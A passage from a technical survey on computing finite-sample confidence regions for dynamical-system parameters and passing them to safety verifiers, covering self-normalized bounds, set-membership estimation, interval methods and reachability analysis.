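where g(z) is exp(−1/z²) for positive z and zero otherwise. This function is infinitely differentiable but not analytic at zero. If the inputs stay within ±2, the noise stays within ±1 and the state starts at zero, the state never exceeds 3. The term containing a is then always zero, and no amount of data reveals a. An engineer who relied on the 1/√T rate would be wrong about a, and the mistake would matter as soon as a larger input pushed the state past 4. In another counterexample the features are analytic but the noise is always π or −π and enters through a sine, which hides two parameters in the same way.

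Ziemann and co-authors have proved that the error of nonlinear least squares, after an initial period, shrinks about as fast with dependent data, such as one long record from a dynamical system, as it would with independent data. Musavi and colleagues prove that the data explore the system well enough for the class of systems they study, but note that theorems in this area usually assume this. One such assumption is hypercontractivity, which limits how far rare, large values can dominate an average. Checking it for a real system requires knowing the dynamics that the analyst is trying to estimate.

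### Computable ellipsoids for linear-in-parameters models

For models that are linear in their parameters, the constants can be explicit. Let φ_t be the vector of known functions at measurement t, V = Σφ_tφ_tᵀ and S = Σφ_t·w_t. The least-squares error is V⁻¹S, so a bound on S gives a region for θ*. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) derives such a bound for noise that is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, given everything observed before it.

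Their proof has the same structure as universal inference. For any fixed vector λ, the quantity

M(λ) = exp(λᵀS/σ − ½λᵀVλ)

has an expected value of at most 1, which follows from applying the sub-Gaussian inequality to one measurement at a time. The λ that makes M largest depends on the data, so the proof can't simply use that one. It averages M over a Gaussian distribution for λ, chosen in advance with covariance B⁻¹. The average still has an expected value of at most 1, and it has a closed form. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − α,

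Sᵀ(B + V)⁻¹S ≤ σ²·(log det(I + B⁻¹V) + 2·log(1/α)).

The bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, because the expected value of the average never increases as data arrive. Most regions in earlier sections are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. If an engineer recomputes such a region after every measurement and stops as soon as the verifier issues a certificate, the probability of a false certificate can exceed α. With this bound, the engineer can stop at any time. The inputs may also depend on past outputs, as they do under feedback control.

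The usual form of the region is an ellipsoid around a regularised estimate, which adds a penalty θᵀPθ to the sum of squares. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, so the analyst needs a number c such that θ*ᵀPθ* ≤ c². The ellipsoid's radius, measured with the matrix P + V, is then

c + σ·√(log det(I + P⁻¹V) + 2·log(1/α)).

Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification*, replace this sum with the square root of the sum of the two squared terms, which shrinks the radius by a factor of up to √2. Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl (2026), in *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty*, use the refined version and note that a bound on θ* is sometimes obvious, for example when the parameters are concentrations, which lie between 0 and 1.

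When no such bound is available, Simpson and colleagues provide a region around the ordinary least-squares estimate:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ σ²·(1 + ρ)·(log det(I + B⁻¹V) + 2·log(1/α)),

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of V⁻¹B. The analyst still has to choose B before seeing the data. If the inputs are fixed, V is known in advance and B can be a multiple of it. For two parameters at the 90% level, B = V gives a limit of 11.98σ² and B = V/4 gives 9.78σ², compared with 4.61σ² for the exact ellipse under Gaussian noise. The region with B = V/4 is therefore about 1.46 times as wide as the exact ellipse. If the engineer then keeps B and continues to 100 times as much data, the ratio rises only to 1.9.

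That is a modest drawback for a guarantee that holds under skewed noise, changing variance and optional stopping. The guarantee mainly requires a trustworthy σ. Knowing more about the noise can justify a smaller value. If we know only that the noise lies between −1 and 1, we need σ = 1, but if we also know it is uniform, σ = 0.577 is enough.

Simpson and colleagues also show that the choice of model can greatly affect the size of the error bounds. They simulated heat flowing through five connected nodes, with two unknown physical constants. Estimating these two constants gave bounds on the one-step prediction error about 100 times smaller than those from estimating all 35 entries of a general linear model from the same data. Most of the improvement came from the estimate itself being much more accurate with only two unknowns.

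Earlier bounds for several outputs were often looser. Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, use a 2011 bound whose noise term grows in proportion to the number of outputs. The noise term in Simpson and colleagues' bound grows no faster than the square root of that number. For five outputs, this difference alone makes the noise term smaller by a factor of at least 2.2.

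### Nonlinear models

The bound on S also gives a region for nonlinear regression with fixed inputs, if the analyst applies it to each candidate instead of to the estimate. At θ*, the Jacobian J(θ*) doesn't depend on the noise, so it can take the place of the vectors φ_t in the proof. With B set to a quarter of J(θ)ᵀJ(θ) at each candidate, the 90% region for two parameters contains every θ for which

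ε(θ)ᵀP(θ)ε(θ) ≤ 9.78σ²,

where P(θ) again projects onto the tangent plane. This is the exact region for Gaussian noise with known σ, with a higher limit to allow for any sub-Gaussian noise. It also accepts stationary points of the sum of squares that fit badly, as the Gaussian version does. In the decay example, the limit of 0.098 still excludes the spike at t = 0, whose projection is about 3.8. If the main piece is centred on the true values, its highest predicted output at ten seconds is about 0.32, the same as for universal inference with many splits.

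A different approach bounds the error of the fitted curve. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, construct a set for almost any class of bounded functions:

{θ : Σ(f(x_t; θ) − f(x_t; θ̂))² ≤ β}.

Their proof first compares the true curve with one fixed alternative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the alternative can fit the data better than the true curve only if the sum of squared differences between the two is below 8σ²·log(1/δ). For a finite class of N curves, replacing δ with δ/N makes this hold for all of them at once. The least-squares curve always fits at least as well as the true one, so the sum of squared differences between them is at most β = 8σ²·log(N/δ).

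Parametric models contain infinitely many curves, so the proof uses a finite collection that has a member within α of every curve in the class. The size of the smallest such collection is the covering number N(α). After n measurements,

β = 8σ²·log(N(α)/δ) + 2α(n + 1)·(8C + √(8σ²·log(4(n + 1)²/δ))),

where the model's outputs must lie between 0 and C. The second term accounts for the gaps between members of the collection. The set contains θ* at every sample size simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

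We can compute all of this for the decay model. If a and b both lie between 0 and 5, then C = 5, and a simple grid gives a covering number of about 24/α². At 90% confidence, β is smallest when α is about 0.00003, which requires roughly 27 billion curves. Only the logarithm of that number enters the bound, but β is still 2.3, compared with 0.046 for the likelihood-ratio region with known σ, so the set is about seven times as wide. If it is centred on the true values, the predicted output at ten seconds can be as high as 0.57, more than double the true value of 0.271. A verifier couldn't use this set to certify a limit of 0.35, which universal inference with a single split could support.

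The set is this large because its proof needs a bound that holds for every curve in the class, while test inversion needs one only at θ*. The set does allow each input to depend on earlier outputs, which suits learning systems that choose their own experiments. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) extends it to functions that describe how a system moves from one state to the next. But in a simulation with ten parameters, Russo and Van Roy found that several published algorithms based on confidence sets did much worse than their own sampling method. They attributed the difference to the looseness of the sets.

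### Correcting the nominal level

The analyst could instead enlarge the usual region to compensate for the error in its asymptotic approximation. Suppose a theorem guarantees that, for every threshold, the probability that the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds it is within Δ of the chi-squared probability. Then a region with nominal level 1 − α + Δ has coverage of at least 1 − α.

For two parameters and a target of 90%, the correction has these effects:

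| Approximation error Δ | Nominal level to use | Threshold | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 4.61 | none |
| 0.02 | 92% | 5.05 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5.99 | 14% |
| 0.09 | 99% | 9.21 | 41% |
| 0.10 or more | impossible | none | unbounded |

A small, proven Δ would therefore be very valuable. If the best available bound is C/√n, then at n = 64 the correction can work only if C is below 0.8. For a false-certificate bound of 0.001, C must be below 0.008.

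This correction requires an explicit bound on the distance between the likelihood ratio and its chi-squared limit. Anastasiou and Reinert give such a bound for independent and identically distributed data, but the measurements in a regression have different means. These bounds also generally depend on the true parameter, so the analyst would have to take the largest Δ over all possible values of θ*. If a bound controls the averages of smooth functions instead of probabilities, converting it to a bound on probabilities makes Δ larger still. For the decay model, someone would first have to prove a suitable bound and work out its constant.

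### Set-membership estimation

Given a hard bound w_max on the noise, set-membership estimation keeps every θ whose residuals all lie between −w_max and w_max. The residuals at θ* are the noise, so if the bound is correct, the set is certain to contain θ*, even if the model is nonlinear. The noise needn't be random, independent or centred on zero. If the bound is correct, a sound verifier that receives the whole set cannot issue a false certificate.

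The set can also be very small. Suppose an analyst measures a constant 64 times, and the noise is uniform between −0.173 and 0.173, so its standard deviation is 0.1, as in the decay example. The set of possible values runs from the largest measurement minus 0.173 to the smallest measurement plus 0.173, and its average half-width is about 0.005. The classical 90% interval has a half-width of 0.021, which is four times as wide, and it is also less reliable.

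This happens because an error close to the bound excludes nearly all values on one side of the truth. Musavi and colleagues prove that for their class of systems, the set's diameter shrinks like 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, if the noise comes near both ends of its range often enough, as uniform and truncated Gaussian noise do. The sets shrank at about this rate in simulations of a pendulum with two unknown parameters and a drone with seven. The theorem has the same unknown constants as their least-squares result, but the analyst can compute the set without them and needs them only to predict its size. In the counterexample where the state never passes 3, the set correctly places no limit on a.

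The results depend heavily on w_max. In the example with 64 measurements:

- If the assumed bound is 10% too high, the half-width never falls below 0.017, however many measurements the analyst takes.
- If it is 10% too low, the set misses the true value in 99.9% of datasets and is usually empty.
- If it is 1% too low, the set misses the true value in 47% of datasets but is empty in only 13%. In the other 34%, it is a narrow interval in the wrong place, and nothing indicates a problem.

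More data make the last case worse, since each new measurement is another chance for the noise to exceed the assumed bound. An engineer should therefore choose a generous w_max and accept a larger set. Rounding error in a digital sensor has a hard limit, but few other sources of noise do.

Gaussian noise has no bound. But with a standard deviation of 0.1, all 64 errors lie within ±0.315 with probability 90%, so setting w_max to 0.315 gives a valid 90% region. The region's average half-width for the constant is about 0.080, roughly four times that of the classical region. w_max must also increase with the number of measurements, because more measurements make extreme errors more likely.

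A single outlier or a slightly wrong model can leave the set empty. *Set-Membership Nonlinear Regression Approach to Parameter Estimation* (2017) proposes an alternative region that is never empty. The analyst specifies a set E of possible measurement errors, subtracts each error vector in E from the data, and keeps every parameter value that is a global best fit to at least one of the resulting datasets. If E contains the actual errors, one of these datasets is free of noise and θ* fits it perfectly, so the region contains θ*. The region always contains the ordinary set, since any θ whose residuals lie in E fits perfectly once those residuals are subtracted.

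Under certain conditions, this region becomes equivalent to the Fisher-information ellipsoid as the amount of data grows, but it can be much larger than the ordinary set. For the constant with uniform noise, the best fit is the mean of the data. If E allows every error between −0.173 and 0.173, the region extends 0.173 on either side of that mean, however many measurements there are. The region is also harder to compute, because it requires all the global minima of infinitely many fitting problems. The 2017 proposal uses an exhaustive search that discards parts of the parameter space. According to the proposal, similar searches can handle ordinary set-membership problems with about ten parameters.

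I don't think a guarantee against empty sets is an advantage for a verifier, because an empty set is a useful warning that the model or the noise bound is wrong.

### Bounding the noise variance instead

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, adapt set-membership estimation to sub-Gaussian noise with no hard bound. Instead of limiting each residual, they limit the sample covariance matrix of all the residuals. For a single output with assumed standard deviation σ, their set contains every θ for which

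(1/N)·Σε_t(θ)² ≤ σ²·(1 + κ/√N)².

For Gaussian noise and one output, κ = 1 + √(2·log(2/α)) guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at every N. The set is similar to the known-variance chi-squared region but looser, and it also works for several outputs. A quadratic matrix inequality defines the set, so existing methods for designing robust controllers can use it directly.

For other sub-Gaussian noise, κ depends on two constants that exist for every such distribution but whose values are often unknown. Brändle and colleagues suggest estimating them from noise samples, when available. This is practical, but the coverage guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

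They assume a model that is linear in its parameters, but the coverage argument requires only that the residuals at θ* equal the noise, so it also applies to the decay model. At the 90% level κ is 3.45, and the limit on the sum of squared residuals is 1.31, compared with 0.79 for the chi-squared region. In a typical dataset this makes the set about twice as wide as the chi-squared region and nearly four times as wide as the likelihood-ratio region. The highest predicted output at ten seconds is about 0.41.

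The set shrinks slowly as N grows. Brändle and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the inputs, every point in the set is within a distance of order N^(−1/4) of the least-squares estimate, the same rate as for the chi-squared region. In their simulation of a system with three unknown parameters, increasing N from 10³ to 10⁷ reduced the set's volume by a factor of about 1,000, which corresponds to the tenfold reduction in width that this rate predicts.

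If the assumed variance is too high, the set's coverage is safe, but the set may never shrink to a single point. If the assumed variance is too low, the set eventually becomes empty. Brändle and colleagues tested the second case on a linear oscillator, with noise whose standard deviation was 1.1 instead of the assumed 1. Their set became empty with enough data. An ellipsoid based on a chi-squared threshold remained small and plausible, but its coverage was 93% instead of the stated 95%.

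It can take many measurements for an empty set to reveal that the assumed noise level is too low. With one output, Gaussian noise and a 90% level, if the true standard deviation is 10% above the assumed value, the set typically becomes empty only after about 1,200 measurements. With 64 measurements, the set would almost never be empty, but its limit is so loose that the set would still contain θ* in more than 99.9% of datasets.

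## How can a region be computed without losing part of it?

A verifier needs a set it can process, such as a polytope or a list of boxes, but most finite-sample methods provide only a test that accepts or rejects one θ at a time. A program can use such a test to compute an outer approximation of the region, without losing coverage, if it examines whole boxes of parameter values and discards only what it proves to be outside the region. This works well for a few parameters, but computing time grows exponentially with their number.

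### What point-by-point searches miss

Sometimes it is enough to test whether individual parameter values belong to the region. In fault detection, for example, an engineer may have only a finite number of candidates to check, as Weyer, Csáji and Campi note in *Guaranteed Non-Asymptotic Confidence Ellipsoids for FIR Systems*. But a safety certificate has to hold for infinitely many values, which cannot all be tested individually.

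The usual shortcut is to test points on a grid. In the decay example, the 90% ellipse covers about one part in 13,000 of the square where a and b both lie between 0 and 5. A grid of 10,000 points over that square has on average 0.77 points inside the ellipse, so it can easily miss the ellipse. With 10,000 random points, the chance of missing it is 46%. An analyst would notice an empty result and refine the grid around the best fit. Missing a small second piece of a region is more dangerous, because the search looks successful once it has found the first. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, point out that neither gridding nor random sampling is conclusive, however long it runs, because it may have missed a very small subset of the region.

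Tracing the boundary takes much less computation. Arutjunjan and colleagues move outward from the best fit until the likelihood falls to the threshold, then follow the contour at that threshold by solving differential equations. For a two-parameter cosmological model with 580 supernova observations, this took 465 gradient evaluations and 0.62 seconds at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁷. But the method requires an identifiable model, and if the region has several pieces, it traces only the one it starts from.

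Searching the region directly for the worst prediction is risky too. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that works only if both its components do. Six tests of one component and eight of the other all succeed. If the components work with probabilities r₁ and r₂, this happens with probability r₁⁶r₂⁸, and the 90% region contains every pair for which that probability exceeds 10%. The system's reliability, r₁r₂, can be as low as 0.681 in this region, and 0.681 is a valid 90% lower limit.

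An optimiser that stops early at r₁ = r₂ = 0.85 would report 0.7225 instead. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's reliability is 0.72, so the reported limit is too high whenever all the tests succeed. That happens in 11.3% of datasets, so coverage is at most 88.7%. Li's algorithm avoids this by reporting a lower bound that holds over all the parameter space it hasn't excluded, so the limit stays valid even if the program stops early. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) states the general rule that numerical steps should only ever enlarge a region.

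### Bounding a function over a whole box

Interval arithmetic can test infinitely many parameter values at once. It replaces each number with an interval and computes an interval that contains every possible result. If a lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the decay model's output at one second lies between 1.9·exp(−0.3) ≈ 1.41 and 2.1·exp(−0.1) ≈ 1.90. A function that returns such an interval for any box is called an inclusion function. Interval arithmetic software rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding errors can only widen the result.

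The interval is often wider than necessary, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For x between 0 and 1, x − x² lies between 0 and 0.25, but subtracting the interval for x² from the interval for x gives −1 to 1. Kieffer and Walter reduce this problem with a centred form, which takes the function's value at the middle of the box and adds and subtracts the largest change the derivatives allow. In this example, it gives −0.25 to 0.75. Smaller boxes also give tighter bounds.

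Some statistics have no formula suitable for interval arithmetic. *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) instead uses a bound on the rate of change. If a function changes by at most K per unit of θ, then on an interval of half-width r it stays within Kr of its value at the midpoint. A grid search can use this bound to guarantee that it loses no part of the region, if the analyst discards a cell only when its midpoint fails the test by more than Kr.

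### The SIVIA algorithm

Jaulin and Walter's algorithm, SIVIA (Set Inverter Via Interval Analysis), applies these bounds systematically. Suppose the region contains every θ for which a function g(θ) is at most some limit. Starting with one large box, the program does the following:

1. Compute an interval that contains all values of g on the box.
2. If the whole interval is within the limit, accept the box, because all of it belongs to the region.
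3. If the whole interval is above the limit, reject the box, because none of it belongs to the region.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and test both halves. If the box is already narrower than a chosen precision, store it as undecided.

The accepted boxes form an inner approximation, and the accepted and undecided boxes together form an outer approximation.

The decay model's 90% chi-squared region limits the sum of squared residuals to 0.789. In the box where a is between 4 and 5 and b is between 0 and 5, the predicted first value is always at least 4, but the first measurement is close to 2. That residual alone adds about 4 or more to the sum, so the program can reject the whole box, a fifth of the search square, in one step.

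The verifier must also receive the undecided boxes, because θ* may be in one of them. Kieffer and Walter used a precision of 0.005 for the decay model, which gives final boxes with sides of about 0.0049. If the region has the size and shape of the 90% ellipse and the interval bounds are exact, the accepted boxes alone would fill only about 60% of the region's area and would contain θ* with a probability of about 72% instead of 90%.

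Including the undecided boxes restores the guarantee but gives a set with about 1.4 times the region's area. The highest predicted output at ten seconds could rise from 0.303 to as much as 0.319, so a verifier might be unable to certify a limit of 0.31. With box sides one-eighth as long, that maximum would stay below 0.306.

### Contractors and the initial box

A contractor shrinks a box without cutting it in half, and the smaller box still contains every point of the region that was in the original. *Contractor Filters* (2026) distinguishes this reliability from a contractor's strength, since two reliable contractors may shrink the same box by different amounts.

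For the chi-squared region, algebra gives a contractor. No squared residual can exceed 0.789, so every prediction must be within 0.888 of its measurement. The prediction at t = 0 is a, so if the first measurement is 2, a must lie between about 1.11 and 2.89. If the later measurements are close to the noise-free signal, applying the same condition to them limits b to between about −0.04 and 0.87. The contractor thus reduces the whole plane to a small box.

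SIVIA explores only the initial box, so if the analyst guesses that box, the guarantee depends on θ* lying inside it. Deriving the box from the region's definition removes this assumption, but works only if the region is bounded. Boxes that survive at the edge of the search area suggest that the region may continue beyond it, but a separate piece outside would not produce such boxes.

### Two regions enclosed in full

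Kieffer and Walter applied SIVIA to LSCR regions, where at least q of the m correlation sums must be positive and at least q negative. For each sum, their contractor removes parts of the original box where that sum cannot be positive, which gives m smaller boxes. Every point of the region in the original box lies in at least q of these, so the contractor returns a box that encloses all points shared by at least q of them. It then repeats this for the requirement that at least q sums be negative.

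For the decay model, inner and outer approximations of a 90% region were computed over the square where both parameters range from 0 to 5. The contractors helped only with small boxes close to the region. Each correlation sum contains the parameters many times, so its interval bounds are loose on large boxes.

In Kieffer and Walter's second model, a substance enters one compartment, moves to a second at rate k₂₁ and back at rate k₁₂, and leaves the system from the first at rate k₀₁. The output is the amount in the second compartment. They treated k₂₁ = 0.5 as known and estimated the other two rates from 64 measurements simulated with true values k₀₁ = 1 and k₁₂ = 0.25. Because swapping the values of k₀₁ and k₁₂ leaves the output unchanged, the 90% region had one piece around the true values and another around the swapped ones.

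A search that started from one best fit and covered only the points connected to it would have found only one piece. If it were equally likely to find either, coverage would fall from 90% to about 45%. Missing a piece wouldn't affect a safety limit on the second compartment, where both pieces predict similar amounts. But for the first compartment, the swapped rates predict more of the substance, and the difference is 1.5 times the amount in the second. A limit there could hold throughout the piece that was found but fail at the true values in the piece that was missed.

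Verifiers that require a convex set can still handle a region in two separate pieces if they check each piece separately and issue a certificate only when both pass. A single convex set containing both pieces would also be sound, but it would include the values between them, which the data rule out.

### Ellipsoids for linear models

For linear-in-parameters models, Sign-Perturbed Sums (SPS) regions have an outer approximation that needs no bisection. Weyer and colleagues start by rewriting the SPS test as

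(θ − θ̂)ᵀΦ(θ − θ̂) ≤ r(θ),

where Φ = Σφ_tφ_tᵀ and r(θ) is the q-th largest statistic among the sign-flipped copies. If r(θ) were constant, the region would be an ellipsoid, so the task is to find a constant that is large enough for every θ in the region.

For each sign pattern, the program finds the largest value of the left-hand side that is no greater than that pattern's statistic. Every θ in the region satisfies this condition for at least q patterns, so the q-th largest maximum is a safe constant. Each maximisation is non-convex, but a related convex problem, its dual, has the same optimal value and can be solved with standard software. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a safe upper bound, even if the solver stops before the optimum.

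Weyer and colleagues measured the extra area in 500 simulations of a system whose output is a weighted sum of its last two inputs. With Gaussian noise of varying variance and 100 statistics per test, the 95% regions had these average areas and coverages:

| Data points | Asymptotic ellipse | Exact SPS region | Enclosing ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.075 (93.4%) | 0.086 (95.0%) | 0.139 (98.4%) |
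| 200 | 0.018 (96.0%) | 0.019 (96.6%) | 0.024 (99.0%) |

The enclosing ellipse is about 27% wider than the exact region with 50 data points and 13% wider with 200. For a system with eight parameters and 800 points, the enclosing ellipsoid took about 30 seconds to compute on a laptop and was roughly 15% wider in each direction than the asymptotic ellipsoid. The extra width is worth accepting for a convex set with guaranteed coverage. But the method requires a linear model. The ellipsoid is centred on the least-squares estimate, and for a nonlinear model it might have to stretch across several distant pieces of the exact region.

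### Computing time

With two parameters, the undecided boxes lie along a curve, so halving the sides of the final boxes roughly doubles the number left undecided. With ten parameters, they lie along a nine-dimensional surface, and the number grows about 512-fold. Jaulin and Walter considered problems with fewer than ten parameters realistic. *Interval Superposition Arithmetic for Guaranteed Parameter Estimation* (2018) identifies loose bounds on large boxes as a bottleneck, because the program has to bisect boxes that it could have rejected immediately with tighter bounds.

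Regions can be computed for more parameters when the model is linear. Kieffer used a contractor designed for SPS to enclose 95% regions for 20 parameters, starting from a box with each parameter between −10,000 and 10,000. Only outer approximations were feasible, but they are enough for verification. The largest width of these approximations shrank at about the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

Many physical models are differential equations with no formula for the output. The program then needs a validated solver, which computes bounds guaranteed to contain the solution for every parameter value in a box. Paulen, Villanueva and Chachuat, in *Guaranteed Parameter Estimation of Nonlinear Dynamic Systems using High-Order Bounding Techniques*, represent each solution as a polynomial in the parameters plus a bound on the error. They also use linear programming to shrink boxes, and reuse a polynomial for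 smaller boxes once it is accurate enough. They tested this on a model of bacteria digesting organic waste, with six state variables and hard bounds on the measurement errors:

| Unknown parameters | Boxes processed | Total time | Time per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,229 | 49 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
| 3 | 3,488 | 111 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 3,130 | 35 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| 7 | 4,225 | 5.3 hours | 4.5 seconds |

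The numbers of boxes aren't directly comparable because the stopping criteria differed, but the time per box rose about 500-fold. A simpler interval method failed to converge within a million steps, even with two parameters. The initial ranges were also narrow: one growth rate with a true value of 1.2 had to lie between 1.15 and 1.25. Much wider ranges would make the computation far longer. Paulen and colleagues concluded that problems with more than ten parameters would require tighter bounds with less computation. *Estimation of consistent parameter sets for continuous-time nonlinear systems using occupation measures* (2013) uses convex relaxations instead.

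Newer global-optimisation methods can enclose all parameter values that fit nearly as well as the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, do this for a five-parameter formula that predicts an AI model's error from its size and amount of training data. Their program computes a lower bound on the fitting error over each box of parameter values and discards the box if that bound is too high. For any tolerance ε, it returns a set that includes every fit within ε/2 of the minimum and none beyond ε, so the analyst has to set ε to twice the distance they want to cover. A related algorithm directly bounds the predictions of all these fits. Both guarantees apply only within the chosen search domain. The tolerance does not itself guarantee coverage, so a confidence region would still need a statistically valid threshold.

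They also found that, on four published datasets, the best of 3,125 ordinary local searches had a fitting error 2% to 180% above the global minimum.

Errors of this kind matter for the Global-Fit-Gap method, which tests each θ by comparing the best fit to the real data with the best fits to artificial datasets. To reject a whole box, a program would have to prove that, for every θ in the box, most of the artificial datasets have no fit as good as the best fit to the real data. A local search can't prove this, because it may miss a better fit. The program would need a certified global optimisation for many artificial datasets in every box, which would take far more computation than a sum of squares.

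## What does a verifier prove when it is given such a region?

A verifier that receives a confidence region tries to prove that the model is safe for every θ in it. For dynamical models, the usual method is reachability analysis, which computes a set that encloses every state the system can reach. If this set contains no unsafe state, the model is safe for every θ in the region. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the set may also include states the system cannot reach.

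### Unknown constants as extra states

A reachability program starts from a set of initial states and moves the whole set forward in time. To include unknown parameters, the engineer adds them to the state. The decay model becomes

dx/dt = −b·x, db/dt = 0, with x(0) = a.

The state is now the pair (x, b), the initial set is the confidence region for (a, b), and b keeps its initial value along every trajectory. *Peak Estimation for Uncertain and Switched Systems* (2021) describes this construction for any set of unknown constants. The construction makes the computation harder because b multiplies x, which makes a system that is linear for known b nonlinear in (x, b).

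The extra state preserves the link between a and b. Some methods, such as the one in *Reachability Analysis for Robustness Evaluation of the Sit-To-Stand Movement* (2018), a paper on powered leg supports, instead give each parameter its own interval. Separate intervals bring back the implausible corner where a is high and b is low.

Because the parameters never change, the computed set also records which states belong to which parameter values. *REFINE* (2022), a trajectory-planning method, computes one reachable set for a range of parameters and then takes the slice for a single value.

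The program's input must also specify that the parameters are constant. Huang, Luo and colleagues illustrate this in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) with a simple car whose turning rate is uncertain. Suppose the car drives at unit speed for one second, turning at a constant rate between −π/2 and π/2 radians per second. Its possible final positions form an arc from (0.64, −0.64) through (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.64). If the rate can vary during the drive, the arc widens into a region.

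Even with a constant rate, any convex enclosure of the arc includes points behind it, such as (0.7, 0), where the car cannot be after one second. A verifier might then report a possible collision with another vehicle at that point. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem with polynomial zonotopes, sets that can bend to follow the arc.

### Converting a region to an accepted shape

Many tools use zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope whose generators lie along the axes. Applying a linear map to a zonotope or adding two zonotopes gives another zonotope, so moving them forward in time takes little computation. Ellipsoids are more compact, but the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) introduces a family of sets that combines both shapes.

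CORA, a widely used toolbox, supports boxes, zonotopes, ellipsoids, polytopes and polynomial zonotopes. According to *Manual v2026* by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, it can analyse linear and nonlinear systems with uncertain parameters.

If the verifier needs a zonotope, the analyst must enclose the ellipsoid in one. In *Scalable Zonotope-Ellipsoid Conversions using the Euclidean Zonotope Norm*, Gaßmann and Althoff first transform the ellipsoid into a ball. They spread generators evenly over the ball's surface, scale the resulting zonotope until it contains the ball, and reverse the transformation. In two dimensions, m evenly spread generators give a polygon with 2m sides.

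For the 90% ellipse in the decay example, centred on the true values, the conversion has these effects:

| Set given to the verifier | Area relative to the ellipse | Largest output at ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 1.00 | 0.303 |
| Zonotope, 8 generators | 1.01 | at most 0.304 |
| Zonotope, 4 generators | 1.05 | at most 0.306 |
| Zonotope, 3 generators | 1.10 | at most 0.309 |
| Zonotope, 2 generators | 1.27 | at most 0.318 |
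| Box along the axes | 1.99 | 0.322 |

Three generators are therefore enough to certify a limit of 0.31, but the box is not. With many parameters, the conversion loses much more accuracy or needs many more generators. In ten dimensions, a cube around a ball has about 400 times the ball's volume. Gaßmann and Althoff's bound on the gap between the two sets shrinks like m^(−1/n) for m generators in n dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many generators.

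A curved or disconnected region can be given to the verifier as a union of boxes computed by SIVIA, and every box must pass verification.

Software can also test whether one set contains another, which helps check a conversion. In earlier versions of CORA, a negative answer could mean either that containment failed or that the test was inconclusive. The 2026 version distinguishes these cases. Only a positive answer shows that the converted set contains the whole region.

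### Certifying a limit of 0.31

The decay example has a formula for the output at ten seconds, so a short calculation can replace the reachability program. The logarithm of the output is log a − 10b. The curve log a never rises above its tangent at a = 1.96, so

log a − 10b ≤ log 1.96 + (a − 1.96)/1.96 − 10b.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so its maximum over the ellipse has an exact formula. That maximum is −1.1925, so the output is at most exp(−1.1925) ≈ 0.3035 for every pair in the ellipse, which proves that the whole ellipse satisfies a limit of 0.31.

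In practice, the ellipse is centred on the estimate, so the verifier's result varies between datasets. If the estimates are approximately Gaussian, the verifier certifies the limit of 0.31 in about 65% of datasets using the ellipse and in about 24% using the box. The system is safe in all of them, so every refusal occurs because the method is conservative.

Suppose the ellipse has 75% coverage instead of its nominal 90%. The calculation above is still correct for every pair in the ellipse, so the verifier issues the same certificates. But the bound on the probability of a false certificate is 25% instead of 10%.

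How much the actual probability of false certification rises depends on why coverage is low. Consider an unsafe system whose true output is just above 0.31. With a correct 90% ellipse, the verifier falsely certifies it in about 1.6% of datasets, because most misses are in directions that don't make the output look too low. If coverage is 75% because the ellipse is too small, this rises to about 4.8%. If coverage is 75% because the estimator tends to overestimate the decay rate, most misses can make the output look too low, and the probability can approach 25%. An engineer who knows only the coverage has to assume 25%, since any of these misses could lead to false certification.

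### Noise during operation

The calculation above concerns the noise-free output. If random disturbances affect the system during operation, the engineer chooses a set that contains them with probability at least 1 − γ. The verifier then checks every θ in the region together with every disturbance in that set. A certified system can fail only if the region does not contain θ* or a disturbance falls outside its set. By the union bound, the probability that either happens is at most α + γ, even if the two events are dependent.

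For example, suppose a Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation 0.01 is added to the decay model's output at ten seconds. The disturbance stays below 0.023 with 99% probability, so the verifier has to allow for an output of 0.327 instead of 0.303. With the 90% ellipse, a certified run then exceeds its limit with probability at most 10% + 1% = 11%.

The probability α that the region misses θ* does not grow with the number of runs, because every run relies on the same region. Disturbances are new in each run, so their probability of causing a failure accumulates. To keep that total at 1% over 100 runs, the engineer can allow only 0.01% per run, which raises the worst-case output to 0.341.

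The union bound also applies to the controllers of Schön and colleagues, which must meet a specification with a chosen probability for every θ in a set. If that probability is 99% and the set is a valid 90% region, the controller meets the specification with probability at least 89%.

### Pipelines based on noise bounds

Some published methods go directly from data to reachable sets. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, consider systems of the form

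x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),

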